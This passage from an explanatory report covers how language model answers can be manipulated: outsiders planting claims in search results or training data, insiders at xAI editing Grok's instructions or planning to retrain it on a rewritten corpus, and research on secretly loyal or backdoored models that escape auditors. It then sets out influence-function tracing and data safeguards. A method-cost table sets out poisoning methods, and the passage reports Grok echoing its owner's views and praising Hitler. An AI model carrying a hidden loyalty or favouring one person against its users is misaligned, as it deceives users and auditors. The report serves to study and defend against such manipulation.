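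Alyukov and colleagues found the same pattern in their audit of chatbots' use of Pravda's millions of articles. On a topic with almost no other sources, one person with a blog can plant a claim about as well as a state-backed network can, at least when the chatbot relies on search.

Planting claims in training data works similarly but takes more pages. In languages with little public text, there are fewer competing pages. A few hundred pages could be most of what exists in Uyghur about a particular person, but only a small share of what exists in English. The effect might carry over only partly to other languages, as in Churina and colleagues' experiments.

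Alyukov and colleagues offer some reassurance. A chatbot repeats a planted falsehood only when a user asks a very specific question about a poorly covered topic and the chatbot's safeguards fail. Hardly anyone would have asked about bixonimania without having read about it. This is less reassuring for real but obscure people, because users often look up job applicants, doctors, landlords and deputy mayors by name, and those questions are specific by nature.

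When little else has been written about a topic, a planted page is also easy to counter, since a few accurate pages can outweigh it, but someone has to notice the false claim first. The bixonimania papers stayed online for almost two years even though their text included jokes about Starfleet and stated that they were fake, and it took a feature in *Nature* to get the chatbots' answers checked. A false birthplace for a deputy mayor would come with no such clues, and the person who planted it might be the only one likely to notice it.

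## Owners and employees who tried to change a model's answers

People inside an AI company can change its model directly, while outsiders have to wait for a developer to collect their pages. Nearly all the public evidence about insiders concerns Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI builds and runs on his social network, X. Musk complains about Grok's answers in public and promises to change them, so his attempts are unusually easy to follow. Insiders at other companies may have done similar things without announcing them.

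### The plan to rewrite human knowledge

In June 2025, an X user complained that Grok was too progressive after it said violence by right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly", a claim several studies support. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it.

On 21 June Musk announced a much bigger change. The next version of Grok would rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors, and xAI would then retrain the model on the result (The Decoder, *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*). He said this was needed because models trained on uncorrected data contain "far too much garbage". *'Too much garbage'* (Kumar, 2025) adds that he invited users to submit "divisive facts" for the training, by which he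 meant statements that are politically incorrect but true.

Critics objected to Musk deciding what counts as an error. Griffin (2025), in *Elon Musk suggests using Grok 4 to re-write all of human history*, wrote that people increasingly get their truth from AI while billionaires and others with agendas change it. Atlanta Black Star's *Embarrassed Elon Musk Vows to Rewrite the Entire Corpus of Human Knowledge* (2025) called the plan revenge on a chatbot that kept contradicting its owner. Musk is right that the web is full of errors, and every developer already discards a lot of it. But his plan, unlike spam filtering, requires someone to settle disputed political questions, such as which side commits more political violence.

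According to the counting formula, changing true mentions into false ones biases a model far more than deleting the true mentions. A model trained from scratch on the altered text would also have no earlier knowledge to counteract the false mentions.

However, Grok would have to judge the corpus using what it had learned from that same corpus. If it had learned that right-wing violence is deadlier, it would presumably leave that claim alone unless instructed otherwise. So the owner would influence the result mostly through Grok's instructions, which one person could write and which might be only a page long.

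An owner could afford to generate a training set's worth of text. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of training text. At the prices Slocum and colleagues paid for synthetic documents, generating 10 trillion tokens would cost $8 million to $40 million. Having a model reason at length about every page would cost more.

### Whether xAI carried it out

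As of late 2026, it is unknown whether xAI has trained any released model on a rewritten corpus, or what effect any such training had.

Grok 4 probably came too early to have been trained on a rewritten corpus. According to LatestLY's *Grok Major Improvement Coming* (2025), Musk wrote on 14 July 2025 that Grok 4, which people were already using, was xAI's V6 foundation model and that V7 was still in training. He had announced the plan 23 days earlier, which left very little time to rewrite a corpus and then pretrain a model on it.

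Musk later described the rewriting as something Grok was already doing. Telecom Live's *Grok can rewrite Wikipedia to remove falsehoods and add missing context* quotes him as saying on the All-In podcast that Grok examines a web page, book or PDF, identifies what is true, partly true, false or missing, and rewrites it. The article presents this as a way to clean up training data, but Musk's description doesn't establish which model, if any, was trained on the results.

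xAI's own disclosures don't settle the question. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, which scores the company's openness, marks some items about training data as not disclosed. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) mentions synthetic data in its description of safety training, but that term covers anything a machine wrote. In its card for Grok 4.6, xAI discloses extra training on anonymised data from the coding tool Cursor. Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (2026) describes plans to use internal company data as well. Neither of those is the rewritten corpus.

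A California law might force more disclosure. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* explains that the law requires developers to publish documentation about their training data, including their use of synthetic data. xAI sued to block it in December 2025, and the case had reached an appeals court by mid-2026. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's argument that its datasets are trade secrets. Any developer could have commercial reasons to argue this, so the lawsuit isn't evidence that xAI is hiding a rewritten corpus.

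### A rewritten encyclopaedia

Musk's rewriting has produced one public result, the online encyclopaedia Grokipedia, which xAI launched on 27 October 2025. Musk said his team told Grok to go through the top million Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete" (Tuquero, PolitiFact, 2025).

Indicator's *Grokipedia cites a Nazi forum and fringe conspiracy websites* found that over half of Grokipedia's entries largely follow Wikipedia. A smaller group, often on sensitive topics, was significantly rewritten, with many less reputable sources added. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found lower-quality sources in articles about members of the US Congress and the UK Parliament. Its close reading of the entries on Keir Starmer and the congresswoman Pramila Jayapal found more emphasis on alleged controversies, though two articles are too few to establish a pattern.

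*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites two earlier comparisons, one of 6 pairs of articles and one of 395. They found that both encyclopaedias mostly framed subjects in left-leaning ways, though Grokipedia was modestly but consistently to the right of Wikipedia. If xAI trained a model on text like Grokipedia's, the model's answers about politicians would probably change much more than its answer about the capital of France.

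Some of the slant involves no false statements. Both encyclopaedias report that Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, signed a restrictive abortion law in 2019, but Grokipedia's sentence begins by calling him "a longstanding pro-life advocate". *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) ran both sentences through a program that estimates whether a text's author supports conservatives. The program gave a probability of 0.000005 for Wikipedia's sentence and 0.9999996 for Grokipedia's. These figures measure the program's confidence, not the strength of the slant, but they show how much a few words can change the impression a sentence gives.

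The same study reports that Grokipedia started with about 885,000 articles and that AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026. As with the Pravda network, the citations suggest that these systems retrieved the articles rather than trained on them. But other developers can also collect the articles for training, so Musk, who controls his own company's models, may also influence those of rival companies.

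### Changes to Grok's instructions

The best-documented changes to Grok involved its system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up the false claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa when replying to X posts about sport, entertainment and business software. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces xAI's explanation that someone had made an unauthorised change at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

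xAI promised to publish its system prompts, add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The company already had a review process, which the person had bypassed. As VentureBeat notes, xAI named no one and gave no technical details. Grok itself blamed "some rogue employee" when a user asked, but a chatbot doesn't observe who edits its prompt, so its answer is no independent confirmation.

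In a similar case in February, an employee had instructed Grok to ignore sources that described Musk or Donald Trump as spreading misinformation. xAI reversed the change and called it unauthorised. One person could evidently change a widely used chatbot's answers, at least for a short time.

An authorised change also went wrong in early July 2025. After xAI told Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". PolitiFact quotes a post in which Grok recommended Hitler as the person to deal with "vile anti-white hate". xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the instruction.

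### Audits across versions

To test how Grok's instructions affected its answers, New York Times reporters asked it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, using the system prompts xAI had given it at different times. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the less-noticed finding that about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. If xAI wanted a general shift to the right, its instructions had the opposite effect on many questions.

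The answer that had started the argument in June also changed. Grok avoided saying which side had been more violent since 2016 when it was given its May prompt, but with the July prompt it answered that data associated the left with more violent incidents.

A business version without these instructions gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This suggests that much of the slant in mid-2025 came from a few lines of instructions, not from training data. The comparison is less conclusive if the two versions also differed in other ways.

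A later audit, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), compared two Grok models. Simulated users with various political identities discussed abortion with Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July, with 250 conversations per model. With strongly liberal users, Grok's average position moved from 9.24 to 4.41 on the study's scale. With moderately liberal users, it was 5.05 both times. Grok usually avoided taking a position, so the averages for strongly liberal users come from only 34 and 44 answers. The two models may differ in pretraining and post-training, so the comparison can't show what caused the change.

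### What each method costs an insider

The estimates below combine the Grok cases with the earlier experiments.

| Method | Cost | Speed | Visibility | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the instructions | Almost nothing | Minutes | Obvious to anyone who can read them | Can target one topic, but often affects others |
| Post-training | Tens of dollars for one claim in a 70-billion-parameter model, far more for a tested commercial release | Hours to weeks | Colleagues can inspect the data, while outsiders see only the answers | Good on questions close to the examples, less reliable elsewhere |
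| Changing pretraining data | Millions of dollars for a new run, almost nothing extra if the company already plans one | Months | A few hundred documents are very hard to find among trillions of tokens | Good for obscure facts, poor for famous ones |

An owner who wants a different answer by tomorrow will probably change the model's instructions, while an employee who wants to hide a change for years has more reason to alter the training data and wait for the next training run. Post-training suits changes to how a model handles a whole subject. To teach Grok 4.20 to refuse certain requests, xAI trains it on examples of reasoning about its refusal policy, then uses reinforcement learning on harmful and harmless questions. An insider could use the same process to make a model evade questions about the company's owner.

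### Why the answer doesn't reveal the method

A user once asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and WBUR (2025) reports that the answer became "low fertility rates", a concern of his. If the change happened overnight, xAI can't have pretrained a new model, but it could have edited Grok's instructions or fine-tuned the existing model. Grok could also have found Musk's complaint in a search.

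A model may give its owner's opinion even if nobody tried to make it do so. Shortly after Grok 4's release, users noticed that it looked up Musk's posts before answering some controversial questions. The news agency AFP got this result when it asked whether humans should colonise Mars, according to its report in Space Daily. xAI's explanation, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison, was that Grok reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and that xAI had made it, and then searched for what the company or Musk thought. xAI then added an instruction that responses must come from independent analysis.

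Willison had reached a similar explanation. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that asking "Who should one support" instead of "Who do you support" produced a more detailed answer with a range of sources. That fits xAI's account, but it doesn't rule out that some earlier training had encouraged the model to search for Musk's views.

A chatbot's own explanation doesn't establish why its answers changed. Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* quotes Grok's explanation that its climate answers changed because of xAI's efforts to make it "politically neutral". xAI didn't comment, and the explanation could have come from news articles. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes another unresolved case, in which Grok's answers questioned the Holocaust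 death toll at about the time of the South Africa incident. xAI didn't clarify whether the same change had caused both.

Published instructions are some evidence of how a company steers its model, but they don't establish how the model will behave. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a paper on auditing ideological bias, reproduces a Grok 4 prompt that instructed the model to take a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" when users demanded a partisan answer. The Decoder points out that xAI can change Grok's responses on its servers without changing the published prompt.

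### Hidden loyalties

Musk announced his plan on X, so critics could respond immediately. An insider could instead make a model favour someone without telling anyone. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), Kwon and colleagues call this a secret loyalty, which they define as a model advancing a particular person's or organisation's interests without the knowledge of users, auditors or the businesses running it. They think public scrutiny and market pressure may be able to deal with open loyalties, but that secret ones also need technical defences.

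One reason for concern is that few people would have to take part. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, is most concerned about company leaders and governments. Senior executives can access the training systems, bypass monitoring, and use versions of a model without its usual refusals. They are also likely to keep their jobs after AI has replaced much of the research staff, leaving fewer people to object. A widely used model could then help a small group concentrate power or, at the extreme, stage a coup. Forethought, a research group that studies such risks, argues in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* that data poisoning becomes potentially catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research.

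According to Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, Kwon and colleagues classify loyalties by when they take effect and by what the model can do. The narrowest are fixed responses to a specific trigger, while in the broadest the model judges for itself when and how to help. The experiments with false documents are much better evidence for the narrow kind, since they changed specific facts more reliably than opinions or behaviour. Getting a model to pursue someone's interests with good judgement in every situation would be far harder than getting it to give the wrong birthplace.

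The many employees who handle the data might notice such a change and expose it. This is more likely in post-training, where the datasets are small enough to read and an executive who needs several people's help risks a leak, than in pretraining, where no one reads the trillions of tokens. In the May incident, one person bypassed xAI's review of a text much shorter than either kind of dataset.

Evaluations might also expose the loyalty, but the evidence so far is discouraging, at least for tests that rely on asking questions. The post *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes an experiment by Lamerton and Roger, who fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models to favour someone under particular conditions. Auditors with a realistic level of access, who could see only the models' answers, couldn't distinguish these models from ordinary ones. Questioning a model directly never revealed the loyalty,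 even when the auditors knew its general structure. Developers have more ways to find a loyalty because they can also examine a model's weights and training data.

Other sources protect users better against false facts than against favouritism. If an insider makes a model deny that a politician was convicted of a crime, users may find the truth through web search or another company's chatbot. But if the model recommends that politician's allies slightly more often, users may find no page that contradicts any single answer.

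A language model can favour the same person consistently across millions of conversations without human-like loyalty. A commenter on Banerjee's post objects that "loyalty" may be the wrong word, because models lack the continuity of a human mind. Grok's record is not enough to estimate how often models favour someone this way, because users noticed the crude changes and may have missed subtler ones.

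## Tracing a biased answer to its data, and limiting what one person can change

An investigator who suspects that someone has biased a model has to trace an odd answer back to the training documents that caused it. The surest test is to remove the suspect documents and retrain the model, but doing that separately for billions of documents would take too much computation. *Influence functions* take less, because they use one trained model to estimate how an answer would change if a single training document had less weight.

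### Estimating one document's effect

Each document has a *gradient*, a list of numbers showing how the penalty on that document would change if each of the model's weights rose slightly. At the end of ideal training, the gradients of all the documents cancel out. Removing one document upsets that balance, and the weights settle somewhere slightly different. Sindlinger and colleagues derive the resulting change in the penalty on an answer:

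$$\Delta L \approx \frac{1}{n}\; g_{\text{answer}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, g_{\text{document}}$$

Here n is the number of training documents, and the two g terms are the gradients of the answer and the document. The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the average penalty curves as the weights move. The formula divides by this curvature because the same push moves a weight further where the curvature is low. If ΔL is positive, removing the document would make the answer less likely, so the document supported it. The influence score is the same product without the 1/n.

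Suppose a model has one adjustable number, p, its probability of giving the true answer. If 90 documents give the true answer and 10 give a false one, p is 0.9. The gradients for the false answer and for a false document are both 1/(1 − p) = 10, and the curvature is 1/(p(1 − p)) = 11.1. Removing one false document should therefore raise the penalty on the false answer by about 10 × 10 / (11.1 × 100) = 0.09, which is close to the 0.095 increase from retraining on the other 99 documents.

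The formula is much worse for a claim with a single source. If only one document in 100 is false, removing it should make the false answer impossible, but the formula lowers that answer's probability only from 1% to about 0.4%. The formula also has a problem with heavy repetition, because each reworded copy of a planted claim looks harmless by itself. With 500 true and 500 false documents, removing one false document raises the penalty by just 0.001. Sindlinger and colleagues mention this weakness, citing work on how scores for single documents miss the effects of groups. An investigator would do better to gather all the documents that make the same claim and consider them together.

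### Assumptions that neural networks break

The formula assumes that training has reached a single best setting of the weights, around which the penalty curves upwards in every direction. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that large networks have many equally good settings, and that developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. H may then have no inverse, in which case the formula is undefined.

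Researchers avoid this problem by replacing H with an approximation that never curves downwards and adding a small constant to it. But according to *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), the resulting score estimates the effect of adjusting the finished model to predict one document better or worse, with a penalty for moving its weights or outputs too far, rather than the effect of retraining without that document.

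H is also far too large to compute, because it has one entry for every pair of weights. A model with 125 million weights is tiny by current standards, yet its H has about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ entries. Every practical method therefore uses further shortcuts. Even a perfect calculation would be estimating a noisy quantity, because two training runs on the same data can produce models that differ by more than one document's effect.

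*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reported that influence functions performed relatively poorly across various tasks, and suggested that earlier successes came more from the choice of case studies than from accurate calculation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still describes the original form of influence functions as performing poorly in practice.

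### A test with known answers

To check whether influence scores identify the right documents, you need to know which documents the model learned a fact from. Sindlinger and colleagues made this known by training pairs of small models, one on a full corpus and one on the same corpus without the sentences that contained certain facts. The two corpora were 5.6 billion tokens from Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, and 4.8 billion tokens of English Wikipedia.

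The facts came from BEAR, a multiple-choice test with about 32 possible answers per question. Each question comes in three wordings, and a fact counted as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first in all three. The researchers kept only facts whose two names appeared together in at least 10 sentences. For each fact that the full model had learned, they deleted every sentence containing both names. They also deleted sentences with just one of the names, unless that name appeared in at least 30,000 sentences.

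| | Common Corpus | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Facts tested | 601 | 3,221 |
| Sentences deleted | 0.61% | 1.20% |
| Accuracy, full corpus | 18.8% | 20.5% |
| Accuracy, filtered corpus | 15.1% | 17.3% |
| Facts lost, out of those the full model knew | 52 of 113 | 261 of 659 |
| Facts gained, out of those it didn't know | 30 of 488 | 158 of 2,562 |

The filtered models lost 46% and 40% of the facts that the models trained on the full corpus got right. Accuracy fell by only 3.7 and 3.2 percentage points because the models knew few of the facts to begin with, and because new correct answers offset much of the loss. Sindlinger and colleagues think that removing a name like Warsaw also removed a likely wrong answer to other questions, so that a model could now answer Prague for the Czech Republic. Some of the changes in both directions may be due to chance, since they trained only one pair of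 models per corpus and shuffled each model's data separately. Training another model on the full corpus in a different order would show how many changes arise by chance.

They then took the facts that only the full model knew and, for each one, scored the deleted sentences alongside 5 million others. They ranked sentences by their score for the true statement minus their score for a false version. Even with the best method, at most 35% of the top ten sentences contained both of the fact's names for Common Corpus, and 26% for Wikipedia. Sentences picked at random would almost never contain both, so the scores do contain some information.

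The researchers compared three methods, which differ in how they treat curvature. GradSim leaves it out and measures only how similar two gradients are. TrackStar estimates it from how gradients vary across the training text and the questions, while K-FAC approximates it layer by layer. TrackStar did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind. K-FAC did best on grammar, which the researchers tested in the same way, by deleting sentences that contained particular constructions. The table gives the percentage of the top ten sentences that contained the construction.

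| Construction | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars") | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Words like "anymore" that need a negative | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Word order in questions ("Which girls ran?") | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Reflexives ("The boy hurt himself") | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

Keyword search with BM25, a standard ranking formula, found reflexives perfectly and did about as well as K-FAC on questions. It did worse on facts than the best influence method, but the ranking put it at a disadvantage. Subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" leaves only the word "France", so a sentence that never mentions Paris can rank as highly as one that does. Keyword search improved substantially when the researchers ranked by the true statement alone.

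With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences contained only one of the two names, and 19% contained both. Some of these sentences may have influenced the model by making a name more familiar. Others look like a side effect of the method, which adjusts for gradient size and so gives a name more weight in a very short sentence, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

### Documents that state a fact and documents that change the answer

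Commercial models are much larger, and testing them this way would mean training each one twice. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) instead scored pretraining documents for two already trained models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Ranking the whole corpus for a single question would have taken about as much computation as pretraining, so they scored a sample of 5 million documents against 40 factual questions per model.

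The answer appeared in at least one of the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the questions put to the smaller model and 30% of those put to the larger one. The larger model was asked more obscure questions, such as the year the Beinecke Library opened, so the gap doesn't show that influence functions work less well on larger models. The sample may also have missed the documents the model learned a fact from. Many of the documents containing the answer were in languages such as Spanish or Portuguese, so an English keyword search would probably miss them.

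In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens of web text. They used their method, TrackStar, to score all 365 million passages, rather than a sample, against 5,415 facts. The compressed gradients alone took up 87 terabytes. To test each method's top ten passages, they gave the finished model one extra training step on each passage and measured the change in the probability of the right answer.

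| Search method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in probability per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Keyword search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that support a fact, but an extra training step on TrackStar's passages changed the model's answer more. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's choices changed the answer more than sentences known to state the fact did. The extra step measures what a passage adds to a finished model, not what the model originally learned from it.

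A tracing method that works in a small test can fail on a real corpus. TRAK, an older method, scored 0.401 at picking the right sentence from about 300 candidates, where 1 means always ranking it first. With 19.6 million candidates, it scored 0.001.

A false answer is weak evidence that somebody planted a false document. The model in the study got 1,592 of the facts wrong, and TrackStar found a passage that supported the wrong answer for 28.5% of these. Many of the answers with a supporting passage were acceptable, such as calling Ricky Gervais an actor when the expected answer was "comedian". Most of the other influential passages matched only part of the question, which suggests that the model was guessing.

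An investigator could search by keyword for documents that make the claim, then use influence scores to look for translations and indirect support. Confirming the result means retraining. According to Nadkarni and colleagues, that requires saved copies of the model, the internal state of the training program when each copy was saved, and the training data in its original order. Retraining can also take a lot of computing time. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of grammar, checking the scores this way took about 5,700 processor-hours.

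Accusing someone based on influence scores alone would be risky. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that influence functions may identify the wrong data and lead to unwarranted blame. They also warn that the same scores could help someone manipulate a dataset or make harmful requests to remove documents. An employee could use the scores to find documents that support a fact indirectly and that a search for names would miss.

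### Why deletions are harder to trace

An investigator can find a planted document in the dataset, score its influence and ask who added it. Deletion is harder to trace because influence scores can only rank the documents that remain. If someone deleted the documents stating a deputy mayor's birthplace, the scores may show the model guessing it from similar names, but the same pattern would appear if nobody had ever written about the birthplace.

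If the investigator has a copy of the missing page, they can calculate its gradient and estimate how adding it would change the answer. This shows that the gap matters, but to show that somebody removed the page, they need something to compare the dataset with, such as an earlier version or a separate crawl of the web.

Comparing the training data with an earlier version shows exactly which documents were removed or changed, if somebody saved that version before the deletion. It can't reveal a website that an employee excluded from collection in the first place. Comparing the data with a separate crawl can, but routine filtering also removes most web pages, so the investigator has to judge whether more pages are missing than filtering would usually remove.

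Suppose a separate crawl contains 20 pages about a deputy mayor, and the developer's filters normally keep 30% of pages, each with the same independent chance. The filters would remove all 20 with probability 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%. Finding none of them in the training data would therefore be strong evidence of tampering if the investigator already had reason to suspect it for this official. But an investigator who checked 10,000 officials with 20 pages each would expect about eight to have no pages left even without tampering. Real filters often remove whole websites at once, which makes such gaps more common. Deletion is therefore hardest to prove for obscure people, whose facts are also the easiest to delete. If someone had 400 pages in the crawl and none in the training data, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

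Replacing a true statement with a false one is easier to prove, because the same web page may still have the original wording.

### What each safeguard restrains

| Safeguard | Outsider who publishes text | Employee | Owner | User who fine-tunes a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicates | Blocks copies, but not rewordings | Little effect if they can exempt a source | None | None |
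| Source records | Help to remove everything from one publisher | Expose text with no known origin | Work only if others can inspect them | None |
| Saved dataset versions | Show when the text arrived | Expose later deletions and edits | Work only if others hold copies | None |
| Approval by a second person | None | Strong if the software enforces it | Weak, since the owner can replace the approver | None |
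| Comparing models' answers | Weak, since developers collect many of the same pages | Can expose a difference | Can expose a difference | Can expose a difference from the original model |
| Public data summaries | None | Almost none | Reveal only large choices of source | None |

Removing duplicates has the clearest measurable effect. The developers of Common Corpus reported negligible duplication, but Sindlinger and colleagues found a lot in their sample, especially in patents and government filings. They kept only the first copy of each sentence, which removed 52% of the sentences. This check would have missed any copy with even one word changed.

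Source records and saved versions make it possible to discover tampering and undo it, but they don't prevent it. Common Corpus, for example, includes authorship and licence details, so an investigator can check where a suspicious passage came from. To restrain an employee, the records have to be stored where that employee can't edit them. If the person to be restrained is the owner, someone outside the company has to hold a copy, or at least a *hash* of each version. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

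Nobody seems to have measured how well approval by a second person protects training data. Such a review can be bypassed, as one person did at xAI in the Grok incident of May 2025. It would be harder to bypass if the training software rejected any dataset without two people's digital signatures. The approver could at least read the filtering rules, the list of sources and the sampling weights. That would reveal a rule that drops every page naming one politician, but not a few hundred new documents added to a large existing source.

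Journalists and users can compare answers from different companies' models without access to the training data. This works best for detecting bias introduced by insiders, because an employee's edit affects only one company's models, while an outsider's web pages may enter several companies' training data. Agreement between models is weak evidence that an answer about an obscure person is right, because the corpora Kandpal and colleagues studied had little text on the same subjects.

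Differences between versions are also hard to interpret. Sindlinger and colleagues' paired models shared at least 98.8% of their training sentences, yet on about 13% of the facts one was right and the other wrong. Large commercial models are probably more consistent on familiar facts, but an automatic comparison of two versions would still find many accidental differences. Someone who checks a short list of sensitive questions before and after each update has a better chance of noticing a deliberate change.

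### What developers publish

The EU AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template, issued in July 2025, requires the main types of data and the names of the most heavily used websites, but not a list of documents. Readers could learn from such a summary that a company relied on state media or left out a major newspaper, but not that someone had removed 20 articles about a deputy mayor.

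Small additions are just as hard to notice. Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents for their backdoor. At 500 tokens each, those documents would make up about one part in 80 million of the 10 trillion training tokens that xAI reports for Grok 4.5.

Olmo 3's public training data allows much closer checks. Anyone with enough storage can search it for a claim, count how often a name appears or compare it with another crawl. Outsiders can't do the same for Grok or most other commercial models. Ruis studied Cohere's models while working there, and the study released only selected documents from the private pretraining data.

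None of this stops a user from fine-tuning a downloaded model and sharing the result. If the developer published hashes of the original files, anyone who receives a copy can check whether its hashes match. A mismatch shows that the files differ, but it doesn't identify which facts have changed, and harmless fine-tuning also causes a mismatch.
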